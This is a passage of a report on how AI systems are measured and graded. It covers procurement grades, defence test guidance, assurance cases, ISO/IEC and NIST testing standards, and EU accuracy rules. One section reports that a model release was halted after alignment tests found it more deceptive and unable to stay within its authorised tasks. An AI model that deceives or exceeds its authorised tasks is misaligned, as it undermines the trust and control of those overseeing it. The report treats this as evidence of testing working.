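A relative grade is easy for a buyer to understand, and it makes sense when nobody knows what rate of unsafe responses is achievable. However, every grade except the top one, which has a fixed limit, can change even if the chatbot stays the same. If 1.6% of a chatbot's responses are unsafe and the reference rate is 2%, the chatbot is "good". If MLCommons later adopted a reference with a rate of 0.5%, the same chatbot would be "poor". The grade also doesn't show whether 1.6% is acceptable for a particular use.

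An overall grade can also hide where the failures are. Suppose a test has 100 prompts for each of 12 hazards, and a chatbot gives 12 unsafe responses. The overall failure rate is 1% whether each hazard has one failure or all 12 failures concern self-harm. A mental-health charity should look at the results for each hazard before it looks at the grade.

### Test evidence in defence purchasing

The US Defense Department has been reluctant to reduce its test results to a single grade. Its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, and that officials cannot easily generalise from particular tests to a decision about whether to buy the system.

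The guidebook recommends involving testers from the start and keeping them involved after purchase. They should help write requirements that can be tested in practice. For example, if a draft contract required fewer than one leak in 10,000 conversations but left time for only 1,000 trials, the testers could object before anyone signed it and ask for a safeguard instead. The guidebook also recommends using test data in a framework that supports decisions before and after acquisition, so that one good result is not treated as final.

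Later in 2025, two MITRE researchers supporting the Pentagon's testing office proposed a "trustworthiness metric" in *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025). Testers would complete checklists about how a programme developed its system. One checklist has 14 items on the requirements, such as whether they cover logging, bias and ways to replace the model.

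The answers lead to recommendations for testing. If the programme has defined the limits of its hardware, testers should test up to those limits; otherwise, they should test the hardware until it fails. If no procedure exists for replacing the model, they should ask for a demonstration during live testing.

The proposal describes the metric as quantitative, but its output is a set of recommendations, with no published formula or pass mark, so it is more useful for planning tests than for deciding on a purchase. A programme with "yes" answers to 13 of the 14 items could still have missed the most important one. Pomales and Charnetzki were still looking for partners to validate the recommendations in pilots. They also quote a definition of trustworthiness that covers only the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, so anyone turning the checklists into a score would first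 have to decide what the score should measure.

### A release that tests stopped

Companies also use tests to decide whether to release a model, usually by rules that outsiders cannot see. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but Reuters reported in September that the company had dropped the plan (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

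The decision is good evidence that test results can stop a commercially important release. But the public accounts describe the failures without giving a score or a pass mark, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model narrowly missed one minimum score or did badly on several measures, or whether OpenAI set its standards before seeing the results. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, outsiders could not check whether it met the standards its predecessor had failed.

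Government thresholds are also hard to examine. In August, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models, but it had not released the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). There is less reason to hide a pass mark than to hide test questions, because a developer who knows that a model must resist 99% of attacks still has to build one that does.

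### Single scores, profiles and assurance cases

Mark Przybocki, who heads the NIST division behind ARIA, told GovCIO Media & Research that a single number is "often insufficient" to characterise an AI system's performance (*NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*). But using a single number also has advantages. The buyer has to state what matters and by how much, and judges every supplier by the same formula. If the buyer publishes the formula and the underlying scores, anyone who disagrees with the weights can recalculate the result.

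A profile shows the scores side by side without combining them. It would show that A is weak against attacks, and a library that has no personal data to protect could sensibly choose A while the benefits agency rejects it. But profiles rarely produce a clear winner. Greenberg and colleagues prove that measurement trees with the same structure have only a "partial ordering", meaning that one system ranks above another only if it is at least as good at every point in the tree. If two systems are equally good and their results vary independently, the chance that one beats the other on all four measures is 2 × 0.5⁴, or 12.5%. With ten measures it is 0.2%. Someone therefore has to weigh the scores in nearly every case, and without a stated rule, that person's preferences can decide the result unnoticed.

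A buyer can set minimum scores to exclude unacceptable systems, rank the rest by a weighted score, and publish each system's profile of scores so that others can check the choice. This works well for comparing similar products, but less well when the risk depends on how the buyer sets up the system, because the scores don't cover the safeguards around the product.

An assurance case is better suited to that problem. It is a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Its writer breaks the main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. For system A, the agency might claim that the chatbot cannot disclose claimants' details even when an attack succeeds, because it has no access to their files. The evidence would be the access settings and a test with fake records. If the claim holds, the score of 0.30 matters much less and the agency can benefit from A's better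 answers, a conclusion that neither an average nor a profile could have led to.

Assurance cases take skilled work and are hard to compare between suppliers, and the people writing them are tempted to collect only supporting evidence. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, the form of assurance case used for physical hazards. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise. An agency that relies on an assurance case should therefore pay a separate team to look for flaws in it. For system A, that team might begin with claimants who type their bank details into the chat, because the chatbot could reveal those details without access to any file.

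## Writing metrics into standards and law

The benefits agency's minimum scores and weights bind only its own suppliers. A vendor that sells the same chatbot to ten agencies could face ten different formulas for "reliable", and no agency could reuse another's results. Standards bodies can agree on one formula, and lawmakers can require vendors to use it. So far, standards bodies have agreed on many definitions and procedures for testing AI, but very few minimum scores.

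### From proposal to law

*A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026) uses the usual international definition of a standard as a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognised body, that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. Two of the main bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), write AI standards together through a committee called SC 42, whose members are national standards bodies.

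One of those members proposes a project, and the committee votes on whether to start it. Experts then write and revise a draft, and the national bodies vote on the result. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Consensus requires only that no important group keeps up its opposition on a substantial point, not that everyone agrees. ISO usually allows 18 to 36 months for the whole process.

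Publishing a standard does not oblige anyone to follow it. A hospital can write the standard into a contract, and lawmakers can cite it in a law. A vendor can also seek a conformity assessment, which is a formal check that a product or organisation meets a standard or legal requirement.

The effect of those uses depends on whether the standard defines a metric, describes a test procedure or sets a pass mark. ISO 8317, on child-resistant packaging, does all three. The metric is the share of children who fail to open the package. The procedure specifies the children's ages and gives them five minutes to try before anyone shows them how. The pass mark is 85%, and at least 90% of a group of older adults must be able to open the package, so a manufacturer can't pass by making a package that nobody can open. EU law requires the resealable packaging of some dangerous chemicals to meet this standard.

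AI has little that is comparable. The best-known certificate, for ISO/IEC 42001, shows that an organisation has a system for managing its AI, but not how many of a chatbot's answers are right.

### What the ISO/IEC documents fix

Four sets of ISO/IEC documents deal most directly with measuring AI systems.

| Document | Subject | Formulas | Procedures | Pass marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TS 4213:2022 | Performance of classifiers | Yes | Yes | No |
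| TR 24029-1:2021 and 24029-2:2023 | Robustness of neural networks | Some | Yes, mainly for mathematical proofs | No |
| 25059:2023 | Quality model for AI systems | No | No | No |
| TS 42119-2:2025 | Overview of testing AI systems | Relies on existing metrics | Yes | No |

"TS" marks a technical specification, which ISO publishes when a subject is still developing, and "TR" marks a technical report, which only gives information.

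TS 4213 is the closest thing to an agreed set of metrics. It defines accuracy, precision, recall and the F1 score, along with measures for systems that sort items into many categories, and it covers statistical tests for comparing classifiers. It leaves some choices open. One of its measures, Fβ, lets the tester decide how much more recall matters than precision:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

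The hospital's scan reader has a precision of 67% and a recall of 92%. Its F-score is 78% with β = 1 and 86% with β = 2, which favours recall. Two vendors could both follow the specification and report different scores for equally good products, so a hospital's contract has to state the value of β as well as cite the specification. SC 42 has been preparing a broader replacement that also covers tasks such as recommending items and predicting quantities.

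The first part of 24029 surveys ways to assess robustness. The second explains how to state a robustness property and use formal methods to check it, as in the certificates for small changes to an image. Neither part specifies how large a change a scan reader should withstand. The second part is of little use for large language models because few robustness proofs scale to them.

The quality model in ISO/IEC 25059 adds AI-specific qualities, such as transparency, robustness and a person's ability to intervene, to an older model of software quality. A buyer can use the model as a checklist of qualities for a contract to cover, but needs another source for the metrics.

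The newest document, 42119-2, is the first part of the 42119 series to appear. According to ISO (2025), it applies the existing 29119 series on software testing to AI systems, and testers choose their techniques according to the risks. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC DTS 42119-2* (2025) says the 34-page draft also explains how to use AI metrics within those techniques and matches testing processes to the stages of verification and validation. SGS's *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026) predicts that the series will become a cornerstone for organisations that want trustworthy AI, but SGS sells testing and certification, so it has an interest in that outcome. ISO charges 159 Swiss francs for the document, which a vendor can easily afford, but the price is a nuisance for a claimant who wants to check what a vendor means by "tested to 42119-2".

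According to a NIST plan cited by Lane, relatively few of SC 42's projects focused on measurement, and none dealt with monitoring how AI systems affect society after release.

### NIST's draft standard on testing

NIST began its "zero drafts" project in March 2025 to speed up standards-setting and involve more people in it. A zero draft is a nearly complete text that NIST writes with public input and then hands to a standards body. NIST chose documentation and testing from four possible topics. It released its *Outline* (2025) of the testing standard on 29 July 2025, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Seeks Comments on Outline for AI Testing* (2025), and asked for comments by 12 September.

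The outline proposes a framework for designing tests. It prescribes no technical methods, since NIST considers the field too unsettled, so an organisation could follow such a standard faithfully and still choose a poor metric. The main text would define terms, explain what each kind of evaluation requires, and advise organisations on setting objectives, budgets and responsibilities. One appendix would contain worked examples, and another would list methods with their inputs, strengths and limits.

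NIST would then submit the text to INCITS/AI, the private-sector committee that represents the United States in SC 42. INCITS/AI would have to propose the text to SC 42, which would have to accept it as a project. After that, NIST expects to have no more influence than any other contributor to a national body, so the published standard could differ a good deal from the draft.

NIST is well behind with the testing draft. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026) describes the documentation templates, released in July 2026, as the project's first document. Project leader Dunietz says in the slides *AI Standards Zero Drafts* that staff were turning the outlines and comments into concrete text. On 14 August 2026, more than a year after the testing outline appeared, NIST still listed nothing newer. Even if it submitted a draft in early 2027 and SC 42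 took its usual 18 to 36 months, publication would fall between mid-2028 and early 2030. By then SC 42's own overview of AI testing would be several years old, and NIST's text would have to accommodate it.

A consortium of outside organisations is supposed to help. It started with more than 280 organisations as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, and NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium on 29 May 2026. One of its six task groups works on the testing draft, another looks for gaps in evaluation methods, and a third develops tools for annotating AI risks in NIST's ARIA programme.

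NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* said in July that work was expected to resume "in earnest" in August. Individuals can't join, and member organisations must use NIST's set wording to describe their participation publicly. People outside the consortium can comment by email, but they will probably learn little about disputes within the task group until NIST publishes a text.

### What companies asked NIST to change

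Three responses to the outline show how far its supporters differ over metrics. They came from TechNet (2025), a lobby group of technology executives; the US Chamber of Commerce, in a letter (Richards, 2025, *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV*); and Hugging Face (2025), which hosts AI models and datasets.

| Subject | TechNet | US Chamber | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metrics | A standard library of formulas for each kind of risk | No request | Accepted thresholds for the validity and reliability of tests |
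| Attacks by testers | Move from the appendix to the main text | Move from the appendix to the main text | Treat as one of several kinds of evaluation |
| Severity of faults | A common scale | A common scale | Spend most on testing the highest-stakes uses |
| Leaked or outgrown benchmarks | No request | No request | Regular audits, and criteria for retiring benchmarks |
| AI agents | A dedicated section | More discussion | No request |

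All three liked NIST's decision to write a framework, and TechNet welcomed the absence of compulsory methods. But TechNet also argued that calling a model "robust" or "fair" is insufficient without a common way to measure how robust or fair it is. It proposed a library of metrics, each with an exact formula, for organisations to choose from. This would stop two vendors from using the same name for different formulas, but each could still choose the metric that made its model look best unless the library also set a minimum list of metrics for each common use.

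TechNet's letter contains all eight of the Chamber's recommendations in longer form. The library is the most important thing the Chamber left out. The Chamber does not explain why in its letter, but it stresses that standards should stay voluntary and flexible, and regulators could easily turn a list of recommended metrics into a list of required ones.

Hugging Face wanted thresholds for the tests, such as how closely graders must agree, rather than for the AI systems. This could be very useful, provided that the standard fixes the formula as well as the threshold. The two graders who agreed on 92% of safety labels scored 0.16 on Cohen's kappa and 0.91 on Gwet's AC1, so their grades could pass or fail a standard that required "agreement of at least 0.7", depending on the formula.

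The company also warned about leaked questions, citing analyses in which about 3% of benchmark questions could be found in public sources and performance fell by 15% without the leaks. The 15% presumably applies only to the leaked questions, because leaking 3% of questions can't raise an overall score by more than about three points. Even three points could reverse the ranking of two close competitors.

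TechNet suggested basing its severity scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws. That would work for a chatbot that an attacker can trick into revealing claimants' details. It fits less well when a chatbot tells 1,000 people the wrong benefit amount, because nobody has attacked the system. TechNet wanted one scale for every type of model and use. *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that AI developers support, instead asked for separate detailed guidance on advanced general-purpose systems. *Leadership Conference Comments on Proposed Zero Draft Outline for a Standard* (2025), from a civil rights coalition, asked for the standard to include ways to address and avoid harm.

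NIST does not seem to have accepted TechNet's main request. In its August 2026 description of the project, NIST repeated that the draft "will not focus on specific TEVV methods".

### Accuracy and robustness in EU law

Article 15 of the EU AI Act comes closer than the logging and oversight rules to requiring a test score. High-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently on all three throughout their lifecycle. Providers must protect them against faults and against attacks such as the poisoning of training data. If a system keeps learning after release, its provider must also deal with feedback loops, in which biased outputs become new training data.

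The article requires the provider to state the system's accuracy, and the relevant accuracy metrics, in the instructions for use, but it gives no formula and sets no minimum. The maker of the scan reader might declare only its accuracy of 94.7%, which is a poor guide when tumours are rare. Sensitivity is more relevant, but someone outside the company would have to insist that the maker report it.

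Article 15 also requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, in cooperation with bodies such as metrology institutes. It sets no deadline, and the Commission could comply without any benchmark becoming compulsory.

Lawmakers left most of the detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. When the Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, providers who follow it gain a presumption of conformity. Authorities must then assume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless there is evidence that it doesn't. Providers may choose not to follow the standard, but they must then justify their own approach. An ISO/IEC document such as TS 4213 doesn't create this presumption unless the European bodies adopt it and the Commission cites it.

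These standards are late. The Commission requested them in 2023 from two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, with an original deadline of April 2025. In October 2025 the two bodies shortened their procedures to try to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. They also released the first draft, on quality management, for public comment, while they were still preparing a separate standard on accuracy and robustness. The lack of standards was one reason the Digital Omnibus postponed Article 15, which now applies from the same dates in December 2027 and August 2028 as the logging and oversight duties.

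Even a finished standard on accuracy will probably not specify the sensitivity the hospital should demand. It has to cover hiring software as well as scan readers, so it is more likely to set out how a provider should choose and justify a level. Pass marks would have to come from standards for particular products or from regulators who know the field. If the harmonised standards do not appear, the Commission can write its own "common specifications", with the same legal effect.

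### Joint tests by governments

Laboratories in other fields often try out a method together before it becomes a standard. Each lab tests the same sample, and they compare results to find which instructions are too loose. Government AI institutes have started to do something similar.

Nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members can take what they learn to the committees that write standards, but the network itself can't issue ISO standards or impose tests on companies.

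In the first joint exercise, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one model, Llama 3.1 405B. A second covered two models in ten languages and found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and that people still had to check the models that graded the answers. A third, in 2025, tested agents, looking at leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity.

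A standard could apply the language result by requiring a separate safety score for each language that a vendor advertises. If the benefits agency serves people who speak Polish or Urdu, a score from English prompts is likely to be too optimistic. The exercises are small, however, and the models in the first two are now old, so they are better evidence about how to run a test than about how safe current models are.

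### Standardising early or late

According to NIST's project page, standards are needed soon because without them, countries and industries will develop incompatible rules, and AI will change before anyone agrees. Buyers also need standards soon. An agency choosing a chatbot this year will use some metric, and if no standard exists, the vendor will probably suggest one. In the EU, slow work on standards delayed the law that relied on them.

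The case for waiting is that a bad standard is hard to remove, as the spread of the four-fifths rule beyond American hiring suggests. ISO reviews technical specifications after three years and full standards after five, which is slow for this field. Tests can also quickly become too easy for new models. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that new models had beaten its hardest simulated company network so far. If the length of the tasks that AI can finish keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months, it will grow by a factor of about 1,000 during a three-year standards project. Tasks that were difficult when the committee chose them would then be easy by the time it published the standard.

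That is a strong argument against writing particular benchmarks or pass marks for general-purpose models into an international standard, but a weak one against standardising formulas. Precision and recall are decades old and will mean the same thing for next year's scan reader. The same goes for confidence intervals, the number of attempts per task, and the distinction between accuracy per question and accuracy every time. NIST is right that methods are in flux, but it could standardise how testers calculate and report the established metrics without prescribing a method. TechNet's library would be a reasonable place to start.

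Pass marks also make sense where the use is narrow and the harm is well understood. A medical regulator could set a minimum sensitivity for software that looks for one disease on one kind of scan. It should keep that minimum in a document it can revise within months, and cite the international standard, which takes longer to revise, only for the formula used to calculate sensitivity.

### How to tell whether a standard works

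Publishing a standard does not show that it works. Lane, an economist who wrote her report under an agreement with NIST, found very little research on whether standards achieve their goals, and even less on standards for emerging technologies. She proposes that the people responsible for a standard write down in advance how they expect it to have an effect. This "theory of change" traces the steps from inputs (such as experts' time) through activities, outputs (such as the published text), and outcomes to goals (such as trustworthy systems).

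The first outcome is adoption, which is hard to measure directly, so Lane suggests counting purchases, downloads and citations, surveying possible users, and checking whether companies' published material follows the standard. Evaluators could also count the laboratories accredited to run a test, or the products certified. Each of these measures can mislead. A vendor may buy a standard and never read it, and the number of certificates may rise because a law requires them, whether or not the products improve.

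An evaluator measuring the effect of adopting a standard has to estimate what would have happened without it (the counterfactual). Suppose 20 agencies adopt a standard for testing chatbots and 20 similar agencies don't. A good test should predict performance in use, so the evaluator measures the gap between each chatbot's test score and its accuracy with real claimants.

| | Average gap before | Average gap a year later |
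|---|---|---|
| Agencies that adopted the standard | 10 points | 4 points |
| Agencies that did not | 9 points | 6 points |

The gap shrank by 6 points among the adopters, but it also shrank by 3 points elsewhere, perhaps because testing tools improved. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

(10 − 4) − (9 − 6) = 3 points

This method, called difference in differences, assumes that the two groups would have improved at the same rate without the standard. Lane warns that organisations which volunteer for a standard may differ systematically from those which don't. The adopters might have had better testers and improved faster anyway. A government could reduce this problem by introducing the standard in a random order, with some agencies starting a year later than others. A committee choosing between two drafts would learn more from comparing them with each other than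 from comparing either with no standard.

Some effects may take too long to appear to guide a standard's next edition. Lane notes that investments in agricultural research most often took 11 to 20 years to pay off, though she thinks AI's pace could produce evidence sooner. Products also tend to follow several standards at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one, and a result from hospitals may not hold for banks. Standards can also do harm, for example when a government uses them to keep out foreign competitors. Lane writes at one point that consensus standards developed with their users "inevitably increase innovation and greater trust", although her method is meant to test whether they do.

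Nobody has yet applied the approach to an AI standard. The evaluation works best if researchers collect data before a standard takes effect, and they still have time to do so for NIST's testing standard, which is unwritten. They could ask five laboratories to test the same chatbot now, each in its own way, and record how much the scores differ. If the scores are no closer after the laboratories adopt the standard, it has not served one of its most basic purposes, even if ISO sells many copies.
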